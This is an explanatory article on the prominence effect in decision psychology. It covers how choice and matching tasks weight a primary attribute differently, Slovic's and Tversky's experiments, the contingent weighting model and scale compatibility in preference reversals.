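# The prominence effect: why the most defensible attribute counts for more in a direct choice

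## What is the prominence effect?

The prominence effect is the tendency for the more important of two attributes to count for more when people choose between options than when they state how much of one attribute they would trade for the other. It applies when each of two options is better on one attribute. The effect is studied in behavioural decision research, a branch of psychology that compares people's actual judgments and choices with theories of rational choice. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) named and tested the effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, building on an observation that Slovic had published in 1975.

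In one problem, respondents had to choose between two candidates for a post as a production engineer. Each candidate had scores for technical knowledge and human relations, and respondents were told that technical knowledge mattered more for the post.

| | Technical knowledge | Human relations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate Y | 78 | 91 |

X leads by 8 points on technical knowledge and Y leads by 15 points on human relations, so the decision depends on how the two leads compare. When respondents picked a candidate, 65% chose X. Other respondents saw the same problem with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two candidates equally good. Only 34% of their answers favoured X, so the majority preference switched from X to Y when the task changed.

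### How a matching answer reveals a preference

Someone who fills in a missing score doesn't say whom they would hire, so the researcher has to infer it from the score. Suppose Y's technical knowledge score is missing and a respondent writes 80. For this respondent, a candidate with 80 for technical knowledge and 91 for human relations is exactly as good as X, who has 86 and 76. The real Y has the same human relations score as that candidate but only 78 for technical knowledge, so the respondent prefers X to Y.

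If the respondent had written 75, the conclusion would be the opposite, because a candidate with 75 and 91 would equal X, and the real Y is three points better. An answer of exactly 78 would mean that the respondent is indifferent between the real candidates. The same reasoning works wherever the blank is, as these invented answers show.

| Missing score | Real value | An answer that favours X | An answer that favours Y |
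|---|---|---|---|
| X, technical knowledge | 86 | 84 | 90 |
| X, human relations | 76 | 70 | 82 |
| Y, technical knowledge | 78 | 80 | 75 |
| Y, human relations | 91 | 95 | 85 |

If the respondent fills in a higher value than the candidate really has, the respondent prefers the other candidate. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) describes this comparison as the standard way to infer a preference from such an answer.

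We can also use the scores to define "weight". Suppose a respondent multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. X's 8-point lead in technical knowledge outweighs Y's 15-point lead in human relations only if a technical point is worth more than 15/8, or 1.875, human relations points. The respondent who wrote 80 treats 6 technical points as equal to 15 human relations points, a rate of 2.5 human relations points per technical point. The respondent who wrote 75 treats 11 technical points as equal to the same 15, a rate of about 1.4. This second respondent agrees that technical knowledge is more important but still has good reason to hire Y. So the instruction about importance does not settle which candidate is better, and a majority for Y would not be surprising by itself. The puzzle is that, on this reading, 65% of respondents put the rate above 1.875 when they choose a candidate,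 but only 34% do when they fill in a blank.

### The tasks and the terms

Picking X or Y is a *choice*, and filling in the missing score is *matching*. Technical knowledge is the *primary attribute*, which much of the literature calls the prominent attribute, and human relations is the *secondary attribute*. The wording of this problem determines which attribute is primary, but in other problems the researchers have to assume it. For example, they assumed that casualties were the primary attribute of a road-safety programme.

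Researchers also use two other tasks. One is *pricing*, in which a person states how much money an option is worth. An employer might name the highest salary each engineer would be worth, and the engineer given the higher figure would count as the preferred candidate. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic treats pricing as a kind of matching, because the person adjusts an amount of money until it equals the option in value. He describes an experiment by Irwin and colleagues in which people compared an improvement in air quality with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of respondents did both.

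In *rating*, a person scores each option on a scale; the employer might give each engineer a mark out of ten. The results tend to resemble those of choice, although Slovic lists rating scales with cash equivalents on the matching side, and a rating, like a matching answer, is a number. In the first experiment of *Violations of procedure invariance in preference measurement* (1994), people chose between pairs of options, decided whether to accept single options, or rated single options, and in all three tasks the prominent attribute had more influence than it had in matching. Lemli and Landy found a similar grouping when they asked which of two cancer treatments was more ethical to fund, one more effective and the other easier on the patient. Effectiveness counted for more in matching than in choice or rating. It is debatable which of those attributes is primary, so their result is better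 evidence that rating goes with choice than that the primary attribute gains weight in both. Still, giving a number cannot by itself be what weakens the primary attribute.

*Procedure invariance* is the requirement that all these tasks put the options in the same order when they are equivalent ways of asking for the same preference. The standard theory of choice assumes it, and Tversky and colleagues explain why by comparing choice and matching to two ways of weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, as in choice, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale and compare the readings, as in matching. We expect both methods to pick the same object because each object has a definite weight before anyone measures it. If respondents had an equally definite ranking of the engineers, the share who favoured X should have been the same in both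 tasks, apart from chance differences between the groups. Random error in people's answers complicates such comparisons, and *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) cautions that simply comparing proportions may not be a proper test of procedure invariance.

The inference from a matching answer depends on this same requirement. It also relies on the assumptions that more technical knowledge is better, other things being equal, and that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Finally, it relies on the assumption that a respondent who declares two candidates equal in the matching task would have no preference when choosing between them. The engineer problem casts doubt on this last assumption.

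A *preference reversal* occurs when two equivalent ways of asking about the same options produce opposite preferences. In the engineer problem, different people did the two tasks, so the reversal was between groups. But individuals also reverse their preferences. Slovic describes an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 to lose 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the large prize. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Slovic interprets this as a special case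 of the gap between choice and matching, in which the probability of winning is the primary attribute. Preference reversal is the wider term, because a reversal can occur even when the attributes don't differ in importance.

Under the *lexicographic rule*, a person decides by the most important attribute alone and looks at the next one only to break a tie. An employer who follows it compares the technical scores, 86 and 78, and hires X. They would do so even if Y had a perfect score for human relations, or if X's technical lead were a single point. The rule is easy to apply in a choice, and Slovic notes that it is also easier to justify, to oneself and to others, than an explicit trade-off.

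The lexicographic rule gives no usable answer in matching, because no missing score would make the two candidates equal. If Y's human relations score is missing, no number can make up for Y's lower technical score. If Y's technical score is missing, X wins at anything below 86, and at 86 Y wins the tie by being better at human relations. To complete the task, a person has to decide how many points of one attribute are worth how many of the other, a step the rule lets people skip when they choose. The 65% who chose X may not have followed the rule, since anyone who weighed both scores and valued technical knowledge highly enough would also have chosen X.

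### What the effect does and does not imply

In the definition given by *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, preferences inferred from choice are more likely than those inferred from matching to favour the option that is better on the prominent attribute. The definition compares the two tasks without setting a minimum level for the primary attribute in either, so the option that is better on that attribute need not win the choice. Of those who chose between the engineers, 35% took Y. In a 1988 problem about pollution, as reported in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), 48% of 104 respondents chose the option that was better on pollution, the primary attribute. Only 12% of 170 respondents favoured the same option in matching, so the effect was large even though slightly less than half chose that option.

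The prominence effect can occur even when most people choose against the prominent attribute, as in a British experiment during the pandemic. *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* gave participants two programmes, one of which would save more lives for £55 million while the other would save fewer lives for much less money. Among participants in the role of the treasury, 30.6% chose the programme that saved more lives, compared with 40.6% in the role of the health authorities and 47.1% in a control group. When participants in the same three roles instead judged what price would make the programmes equal, at least 95% of each group found £55 million too high, which implies that no more than 5% favoured the costlier programme. Lives therefore carried far more weight in choice than in matching, but an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that these participants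 cared mainly about cost and miss the effect.

The prominence effect involves more than breaking ties. In Slovic's 1975 study, people chose between options they had earlier matched as equally good, and they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute. Someone who is indifferent could let that attribute decide without being inconsistent. Lemli and Landy raise this concern about such designs, and avoid it by fixing all the values in the choice task and comparing the matching answers with them. The engineer problem has the same structure, and most matching answers there put Y ahead of X rather than making the two equal.

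The gap between choice and matching also does not show which of the two is biased. Researchers who compare choice with pricing speak of "overpricing" when a person names a price for a bet but would rather have that amount of money than the bet. Slovic warns that this label does not establish that choice reveals the true preference and that only pricing can be biased. In the engineers example, choosing may give technical knowledge too much weight, or matching may give it too little. It is also possible that respondents had no settled exchange rate between the two attributes until a task required one. Slovic favours this last explanation for complex and unfamiliar decisions, where he thinks people construct their preferences as they answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* likewise presents the gap as evidence that a person's preferences can be incomplete, so that some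 pairs of options have no definite order.

The way a question is asked therefore affects the answer. An adviser who asks for a choice between two complete plans can expect the primary attribute to get more weight than one who asks how much of that attribute would justify a given cost. Experts show this difference too. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, members of the public and experts first set values that made pairs of treatments equally good, with one treatment better on health and the other on cost. When they later had to choose, the treatment with the better health outcome won 92% of the public's choices and 84% of the experts'. Part of that may be the tie-breaking just described. But a health service that funded treatments based on such choices would usually pay for the better outcome, even at prices where its own advisers had judged the two treatments equally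 good.

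## How was it shown, and how large is it?

Most theories of choice before 1975 assumed that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on how much each is worth to the chooser, so two equally valued options should each be chosen about half the time. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, a technical report that preceded his 1975 article, Slovic (1974) predicted that people would instead choose whichever option was better on the more important attribute. To test this, he had people match pairs of options in value and later choose between them.

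### Choosing between options already matched

The largest of his four experiments involved 101 students at the University of Oregon and ten pairs of options. In one pair, the first option was a gift package of $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the second was a package of $20 in cash and coupons worth $18. Each student saw the pair with one of these four figures missing and filled in the amount that would make the packages equally valuable to them. After an unrelated task, the students chose one option from each pair, with their own figure in the blank. A week later they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair according to their importance, and then chose again.

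Slovic put the blank in a different place for each of four groups, so any consistent error in filling it in should roughly cancel. For example, if people tend to write figures that are too low, the package with the missing cash figure ends up slightly worse than the other, and that package is the first for one group and the second for another.

| Pair | Attributes | Mean importance of the primary attribute (out of 100) | First choices that favoured it |
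|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | Cash, value of coupons | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | Wins against the first-placed team, wins against the last-placed team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | Effectiveness in English, motivation | 61 | 81% |
| Secretarial applicants | Typing speed, typing accuracy | 60 | 79% |
| Routes to work | Distance, time | 68 | 79% |
| Car tyres | Cost, tread life | 58 | 79% |
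| Baseball players | Home runs, batting average | 63 | 77% |
| Readers | Speed, comprehension | 65 | 77% |
| Television commercials | Number per hour, time taken per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | Chin-ups, sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

On average, 78% of first choices went to the option that was better on the primary attribute, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The published figures from 1975 are slightly lower, ranging from 62% to 86% with a mean of 76%. The choices were fairly stable, since 80% of the answers were the same a week later.

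In this experiment the primary attribute was whichever one the student gave more points to, so Slovic didn't have to guess what people thought important. A student who rated speed above accuracy, for example, fitted the prediction by choosing the faster typist. However, the students gave these ratings after their first choices, and some may have rated an attribute highly because they remembered choosing by it. The tendency to choose by the primary attribute was generally stronger where one attribute clearly dominated, as in the gift packages, and weaker for the athletes. But the rank correlation between importance and choice was only 0.52, which with ten pairs could well be due to chance.

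The students in Oregon made their first choices in the same session as the matching, so some could have remembered their answers. Memory is a less likely explanation in Slovic's first experiment, where 41 students at the University of Michigan matched two baseball players and two teams three weeks before ranking them. They ranked each matched pair along with two other players or teams, and repeated the ranking a week later. Twenty-two students put the player with the better batting average above his matched rival both times, 6 put the home-run hitter higher both times, and 13 changed their minds. If they had chosen at random, about 10 would have favoured each player twice and about 20 would have switched. The split was wider for the teams, with 26 students consistently favouring the team that did better against the league leaders and 5 favouring the other.

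Other researchers had objected that matching is hard to do and gives people little reason to think carefully. In response, Slovic ran an experiment in which 14 students who smoked drew indifference curves. An indifference curve is a line on a graph that joins all the combinations, here of cigarettes and money, that a person finds equally good. To find each curve, the students marked which combinations they would accept in place of a reference combination and which they would refuse, then narrowed the space between the two regions. Part of their pay depended on the curves, and they also received the cigarettes and money from one of their later choices.

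Slovic excluded five students because their curves depended too heavily on the reference bundle. Of the remaining nine, five reliably chose the combination with more money, which he had assumed to be the primary attribute, and one reliably chose more cigarettes. Another always chose more money unless one favourite combination was on offer, and two had no consistent preference. The nine students chose more money in 141 of 204 decisions, or 69%. The evidence is weak because more than a third of the participants were excluded, but the pattern seems to hold even when people don't have to fill in a missing value.

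Slovic himself raised a more serious difficulty. People might give the primary attribute too little weight when they match, in which case the matched options would not be equal. Someone who then chose the option that was better on the primary attribute would be choosing the one they actually preferred. His last experiment therefore used no figures. He asked 11 colleagues to imagine hiring one of two typists, one faster and the other producing better-looking work, and to assume that they judged the two advantages exactly equal. Ten of the 11 chose the typist whose work looked better.

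He then interviewed six more employees about the same problem. Five chose the better-looking work, and one refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. In an interview that Slovic presents as typical, the employee kept crediting the better typist with other merits, such as intelligence and imagination, and the interviewer had to keep insisting that the two were equal. Some of the employees may never have accepted this.

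### From breaking ties to changing weights

Tversky and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this method. People always matched before they chose, so matching could have influenced the choice. A choice between matched options may also only break a tie. If choosing really gives cash more weight, some people should take the gift package with more cash even when they had judged the other one better, and a habit of breaking ties in favour of cash does not show that they would. The typist experiment guards against errors in matching, but it is especially open to the second objection because the only choice it offers is between tied options.

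In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), participants filled in how many male patients a project must save to be as attractive as one that would save 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% of them gave answers that valued men and women equally. When they later had to choose between projects they had matched, over 80% chose to help the women. A forced choice doesn't let people express indifference, so a slight leaning towards the women, too small to affect the number they wrote, could break the tie and produce that majority.

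Even if the primary attribute only broke ties, it would affect close decisions in practice. Slovic imagined a government undecided between two alliances, one better for trade and the other better for defence. He suggested that if the government considers defence more important, an observer could predict with a probability of 0.7 or perhaps 0.8 that it will choose the alliance that is better for defence. This prediction applies only when the government is undecided. To test whether the primary attribute can also win when the trade-off clearly goes against it, experimenters need options that people have not already made equal.

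In 1988, Tversky and colleagues had one group choose between options and a different group do the matching task, with the options' values fixed in advance. The choosers had neither given earlier matching answers that could affect their choices nor adjusted the options until they were equal. If people used the same weights in both tasks and used the primary attribute only to break ties, only those whose matching answer equalled the preset value would be indifferent between the options. Apart from these ties and chance, the same proportion should favor each option in both groups.

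Across six problems, an average of 62% of respondents chose the option that was better on the primary attribute, but only 24% of matching answers favoured it. Three of the problems show how much the gap varies.

| Problem | Primary attribute | Secondary attribute | Choice | Matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Technical knowledge | Human relations | 65% | 34% | 31 points |
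| Traffic accidents | Casualties | Cost | 68% | 4% | 64 points |
| Pollution | Pollution | Cost | 48% | 12% | 36 points |
| Mean of all six problems | | | 62% | 24% | 38 points |

If the problems are weighted equally, the other three average about 64% in choice and 31% in matching. The traffic-accident problem is therefore far from typical, but the gap in the others is still large. The differences are also unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups. In the pollution problem, where 104 people chose and 170 matched, the gap of 36 percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 5.5 points.

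Each person did only one task, but if the two groups are alike, the results show the minimum share of people who would reverse their preference between tasks. In the traffic-accident problem, 68 people in 100 would choose the programme with fewer deaths, and at most 4 of them could also favour it in matching, so at least 64 would reverse. The same reasoning gives minimums of 31 in 100 for the engineers and 36 for pollution.

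### The traffic-accident problem

In this problem, respondents read that traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year, and compared two programmes for reducing that number. The last two columns below are calculated from the figures they saw.

| Programme | Deaths per year | Cost per year | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 500 | $55 million | 100 | $0.55 million |
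| Cheaper | 570 | $12 million | 30 | $0.40 million |

The safer programme saves 70 more lives and costs $43 million more, so choosing it makes sense only if each extra life is worth at least $43 million divided by 70, or about $0.61 million. By this standard, 68% of the people asked to choose valued a life at that much or more.

Now suppose the cost of the safer programme is missing, and a respondent values each life saved at *v* million dollars. To make the two programmes equally good, they should add the value of the 70 extra lives to the cost of the cheaper programme:

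*missing cost* = 12 + 70*v*

| Value of each life saved | Cost that makes the programmes equal | Programme favoured when the safer one costs $55 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $26 million | Cheaper |
| $0.4 million | $40 million | Cheaper |
| $0.61 million | About $55 million | Neither |
| $1 million | $82 million | Safer |
| $2 million | $152 million | Safer |

Anyone who values a life at more than $0.61 million should therefore write a figure above $55 million. Very few people did, and only 4% of all matching answers, regardless of which figure was blank, favoured the safer programme. Most people's choices imply that they would pay at least $0.61 million for each extra life saved, but almost nobody's matching answers do.

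A respondent might fill in the blank simply by equalising the cost per life saved. The cheaper programme spends $0.4 million per life, which gives $40 million for the 100 lives the safer programme saves. The safer programme really costs $55 million, so this answer favours the cheaper one. This method leads to the same preference whichever figure is missing.

| Missing figure | Real value | Answer that equalises cost per life |
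|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safer programme | $55 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the cheaper programme | $12 million | $16.5 million |
| Deaths under the safer programme | 500 | About 462 |
| Deaths under the cheaper programme | 570 | About 578 |

A person who equalises the cost per life will always favour the programme that saves lives at the lower average cost. So in each row, either the actual cheaper programme is a better bargain than their answer would make it, or the actual safer programme is a worse one.

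Comparing programmes by cost per life leaves out how many lives each one saves, so it doesn't establish $40 million as the correct answer. By the same standard, a programme that saved a single life for $0.3 million would rank above both of these. Someone who values a life at $1 million has good reason to prefer the safer programme, which yields $100 million of benefit for $55 million, a surplus of $45 million. The cheaper programme yields $30 million for $12 million, a surplus of $18 million. A respondent could easily arrive at a low matching answer by calculating cost per life, but that doesn't show that the 68% chose badly.

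The British version of the problem provides some evidence on whether people reason this way. *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* used £40 million, calculated from the cost per life, as the appropriate price for the programme that saved more lives. Participants in all three roles set a significantly lower price, so if they began by equalising the cost per life, most of them must then have lowered the price further. Tie-breaking is also unlikely to explain the choices in that experiment, since nearly everyone who did the matching task thought the real price was too high for the programmes to be equal.

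In every British group, fewer than half chose the more expensive programme, compared with 68% in the 1988 experiment, while the matching answers were about as one-sided as before. The size of the gap between choice and matching evidently depends on who is choosing and in what setting, even when the figures are almost the same.

### Giving both groups the same information

A choice question shows all four values, but a matching question leaves one blank, and this could affect the answers. Respondents who read that a road-safety programme costs $55 million may take this as a sign of what such programmes normally cost. If that figure is left blank, they see only the other programme's $12 million and may give a figure fairly close to that.

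Tversky and colleagues therefore also ran versions of the two tasks, C* for choice and M* for matching, that gave respondents the same information. The primary attribute still counted for more in C* than in M*, so the missing value cannot fully explain the effect, though it may explain part of the gap in some problems. In the pollution problem, 12% of matching answers favoured the primary attribute with or without the added information.

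*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes a problem in which respondents compared two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000 a year. A person who picks the complete clean-up must think it is worth at least $500,000 a year more than the partial one.

Here only the costs are numbers, so a matching question has to leave out one of the costs, and respondents have no obvious cost per unit to equalise. Someone could still treat a partial clean-up as half a clean-up and double the price, but the description gives no reason to use that proportion. The effect therefore does not depend on how easily people can divide a cost by a number of lives. The engineer problem also supports this conclusion, since neither of its attributes is money.

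### The contingent weighting model

The percentages give the size of the gap in terms of people. To express it in terms of the attributes, Tversky and colleagues proposed the *contingent weighting model*, in which the relative weight of two attributes depends on the task. Its linear form is the weighted sum used earlier for the engineers:

*value in a given task* = *a* × *primary attribute* + *b* × *secondary attribute*

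Higher values must be better on both attributes, so the number of deaths becomes lives saved and the cost becomes money saved. The attribute values stay the same from task to task, but the weights *a* and *b* can change.

Suppose one option leads by *p* on the primary attribute and the other leads by *s* on the secondary attribute. The person prefers the option that is better on the primary attribute when *a* × *p* is greater than *b* × *s*. Dividing both sides by *b* × *p* gives the condition

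*a*/*b* > *s*/*p*

The left side is the person's exchange rate, or how many units of the secondary attribute one unit of the primary attribute is worth to them. The right side depends only on the options. It is about $0.61 million per life for the two road-safety programmes and 1.875 for the two engineers.

Procedure invariance requires the exchange rate to be the same in choice and matching, but the prominence effect means that it is higher in choice. A person's preference reverses when *s*/*p* lies between their two rates, because the primary attribute then outweighs the secondary one in choice but not in matching. If *s*/*p* is above or below both rates, the person answers consistently even though their weights have changed.

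One can compare the tasks by taking *b*/*a*, the weight of the secondary attribute relative to the primary one, and dividing its value in choice by its value in matching. The resulting ratio is 1 if there is no prominence effect and falls towards 0 as the effect grows. Stating costs in pounds instead of dollars would change *b*/*a* by the same factor in both tasks and leave the ratio unchanged, so the ratio, unlike *b*/*a* itself, can be compared across problems.

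For the traffic accidents the ratio was 0.19, which means that people valued a life at about 5.3 times as much money in choice as in matching. For the engineers the ratio was 0.82, so a technical point was worth about 1.2 times as many human relations points in choice as in matching.

If we assume that the same ratio applies to everyone, we can also use the model to work out which matching answers should go with a reversal. A person who values a life at $0.61 million in choice would be indifferent between the two road-safety programmes. In matching, the same person would reveal a value only 0.19 times as large, or about $0.12 million, and would fill in about $20 million for the missing cost of the safer programme. So anyone whose matching answer is between $20 million and $55 million should favour the cheaper programme in matching but choose the safer one.

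For the engineers, the range is much narrower. The borderline rate of 1.875 in choice corresponds to a rate of about 1.54 in matching. A respondent with that matching rate would fill in candidate Y's missing technical score as about 76, so a reversal should occur only when the answer is between about 76 and the real score of 78.

The share of people who switch is a poor guide to how much the weights have changed. The two groups in the engineer problem differed by 31 percentage points, but a modest change of weight can alter many decisions if many people are close to the borderline, as they may be when a researcher has chosen values that make the options hard to separate. If Y had led by 40 points on human relations instead of 15, the same change of weight might have affected almost nobody. For the same reason, an average gap of 38 points does not mean that 38% of decisions outside the laboratory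 would come out differently.

In the linear form, each additional point or dollar counts the same as the one before. This is often unrealistic, since a rise in technical knowledge from 40 to 50 might matter more to an employer than a rise from 80 to 90. The contingent weighting model also works if we replace the raw scores with values that rise more slowly at the top of the scale, provided that those values are the same in choice and in matching and only the weights differ.

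The two tasks must then satisfy an *interlocking condition*, which allows them to imply different trade-offs between the attributes but requires them to rank differences within a single attribute in the same order. Suppose that in choice a rise in technical knowledge from 40 to 50 makes up for a certain loss in human relations, while a rise from 80 to 90 does not. The rise from 40 to 50 is then the larger improvement, and matching answers must not imply that it is the smaller one. If they did, the task would be changing how people value technical knowledge itself, and no adjustment of the two weights could account for the results.

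The model can be extended to other tasks by giving each one its own pair of weights. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people compared options with two attributes, such as price and quality. They were more likely to prefer the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched or stated equivalent amounts of money, with ratings in between. This agrees with the 1988 finding and suggests that rating has its own weights rather than exactly the same weights as choice.

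Changes of weight may not explain every kind of decision. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge gambles with two possible outcomes, either by rating their attractiveness or by stating a buying price. The order of preference changed with the task, but the changes were inconsistent with the contingent weighting model. They could describe their results by assuming that people combine the information in a different way for each task, not just with different weights. Their experiments compared ratings with prices and used only gambles, so they are stronger evidence against the model as a general theory than against it as a description of the gap between choice and matching. They are still a reason to treat figures such as 0.19 and 0.82 as summaries of particular experiments, not as constants that apply to other decisions.

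## Why do choosing and matching give different weights?

The contingent weighting model describes how weights shift between tasks, but not why. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and most of them can account for why the primary attribute counts for more in a direct choice than in matching. Their predictions differ when people price or rate options, or make a series of choices that closes in on a point of indifference, so these tasks make the explanations easier to tell apart.

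### Picking a winner and adjusting a number

In 1988, Tversky and colleagues suggested that people who have to choose first check whether one option dominates, meaning that it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. If neither option dominates, they look for a decisive advantage, a lead on one attribute so large that the other option's lead seems trivial. If they don't find one, they take the option that is better on the more important attribute. Neither engineer dominates the other, and neither lead, 8 points or 15, is obviously decisive, so an employer would decide on technical knowledge and hire X. If Y led by 40 points on human relations, the employer might well consider that lead decisive and hire Y.

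On this account, people use the lexicographic rule only as a last resort, which is consistent with a sizeable minority choosing the option that is worse on the primary attribute. The rule can't produce an answer in matching, so the account needs a separate description of that task.

One explanation assumes that people who match start by making the two candidates' leads equal, then adjust for importance, but not by enough. Suppose Y's technical score is missing. Y leads by 15 points on human relations, so giving X an equal lead on technical knowledge puts Y at 71. The respondent then raises this figure because technical points are worth more. Someone who thinks a technical point is worth 2.5 human relations points should raise it to 80. If they stop at 75, their answer implies that a technical point is worth only about 1.4 human relations points, and it favours Y, although X is the better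 candidate by their own standard.

Insufficient adjustment could therefore produce a gap between choosing and matching even if choosers weighed both scores carefully. This explanation is less convincing when the attributes have no common scale. A respondent in the traffic-accident problem can't trade 70 lives against $43 million one for one, and so needs another starting point, such as an equal cost per life. The beach clean-up problem has no obvious starting point.

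### Answers in the same units

*Scale compatibility* is the idea that an attribute gains weight when it is in the same units as the answer. The effect doesn't depend on importance, so it should add weight to a secondary attribute as readily as to a primary one. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, first tested it on forecasts, which don't involve preferences. They gave 77 students the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve American companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value.

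Both groups of students had the same information and were forecasting the same thing, but the 1986 dollar figure carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and only 32% in the rank predictions. In pairs where the two facts pointed to different companies, students who predicted dollars favoured the company with the higher 1986 value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students who predicted ranks.

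Insufficient adjustment might explain this too, since someone who has to name a dollar figure could start from the one on the page. Slovic and colleagues tested this with a task that didn't require naming a number. They described pairs of history students, one with a better grade in another course and the other with a better class rank in a third course. Participants only had to say which student would do better in history. When "better" meant a higher grade, 56% of the answers favoured the student with the better grade, and when it meant a higher rank, 49% did. This small difference appeared even though participants had no number to adjust.

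The same principle may explain why people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that 71% of people chose an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 over a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, yet 67% put a higher selling price on the $40 bet. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so scale compatibility implies that prizes weigh more in pricing than in choice.

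To see how this reverses a preference, we can write the value of a bet with probability *P* of winning a prize *X* as

*value* = log *P* + *k* × log *X*

where *k* is the weight of the prize relative to the probability. If *k* is 1, the formula ranks bets by their average winnings. The safer bet comes out ahead when *k* is less than log 8 / log 10, or about 0.90, because its chance of winning is eight times as large and its prize is a tenth of the other. So a person whose *k* is below 0.90 in choice and above it in pricing will reverse. A certain sum has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the sum that equals a bet in value is *X* × *P*^(1/*k*). The table applies this to an invented person whose *k* is 0.8 in choice and 1 in pricing.

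| Bet | Worth implied by choice | Worth implied by pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 9 chance of $4 | $3.45 | $3.56 |
| 1 in 9 chance of $40 | $2.57 | $4.44 |

The extra weight on the prize adds only about 10 cents to the price of the safer bet but nearly $1.90 to that of the long shot. In general, the effect grows as the chance of winning falls. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman fitted this model to the answers of 179 people, the prize had more weight in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

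They also identified the cause of each reversal by having people compare both bets with a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If they would rather have $4 than play the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot relative to their own choice. If they would rather play the safer bet than take $4, they have underpriced the safer bet. If neither is true, their choices are circular, because they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safer bet. Most reversals came from overpricing the long shot, as the model predicts. Circular choices and underpricing of the safer bet each accounted for less than 10%.

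If the shared unit matters, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic and colleagues asked 248 students to choose between bets and to price them. Some bets paid cash, and others offered prizes such as cinema passes or a weekend at the coast. The students chose the safer bet about equally often, 63% of the time for cash and 66% for other prizes. But they priced it above the long shot 33% of the time for cash and 54% for other prizes, and reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with other prizes. Some reversals remained, perhaps because people can still put a cash value on a cinema pass, though with more effort.

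Reversals don't require risk either. In another experiment, 83% of students chose to receive $2,500 in five years rather than $3,550 in ten, but 71% put a higher immediate cash value on the later payment. The two payments are equally good at a constant annual discount rate of about 7.3%, so most students' choices implied a higher rate and most of their prices implied a lower one. Across four such pairs, students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and priced it higher only 25% of the time.

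Pricing also differs from choice in that people price options one at a time. To test whether this caused the reversals, Slovic and his colleagues had a new group of 184 students rate each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. The earlier payment was chosen in 75% of cases and rated higher in 76%. The reversals here therefore came from stating an amount of money rather than from judging options one at a time.

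### Why bets are a mixed case

In 1988, Tversky and colleagues attributed these pricing reversals mainly to scale compatibility rather than to the prominence effect. The prominence effect could explain them only if probability were more important than money, and they saw no reason to assume that. Scale compatibility doesn't require that assumption, and it also explains why people so often overpriced the long shot.

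Two of them changed their minds after a further experiment with Griffin. Slovic and colleagues had 200 students evaluate twelve pairs of bets by choosing, by pricing, and by filling in either a missing probability or a missing prize. In matching, scale compatibility should give more weight to whichever attribute the student fills in, so a missing probability should help the safer bet and a missing prize the long shot. A choice has no units, so on this hypothesis alone, students choosing directly should prefer the safer bet at a rate between those of the two matching tasks.

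| Task | Attribute that scale compatibility favours | Answers that favoured the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Neither | 76% |
| Filling in a probability | Probability | 73% |
| Filling in a prize | Prize | 49% |
| Pricing | Prize | 37% |

The two kinds of matching differ as predicted, but choice is at the top of the range instead of in the middle. Something else must make the safer bet more attractive in choice, and the researchers concluded that it was the prominence effect, with probability as the primary attribute. Both effects work in the same direction when people choose one bet but price the other higher, which may be why the reversals are so large and hard to remove.

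The argument depends on probability being the primary attribute, which the researchers had inferred partly from the result they wanted to explain. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, tested this assumption more directly. Their 32 participants matched medical treatments that differed in the probability of working and in either effectiveness or pain relief. Participants gave probability more weight than the other attribute when matching. When they then chose between the matched treatments, or rated them, they tended to favour the one more likely to work. This supports the revised view, at least for medical treatments, although the choices were again between options that people had made equal.

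For money bets, then, the gap between choice and pricing is a poor measure of the prominence effect alone. When people match lives against cost, scale compatibility gives extra weight to whichever attribute they fill in, so it widens the gap if they fill in a cost and narrows it if they fill in a number of deaths. An experiment that leaves only the cost blank will therefore tend to exaggerate the prominence effect.

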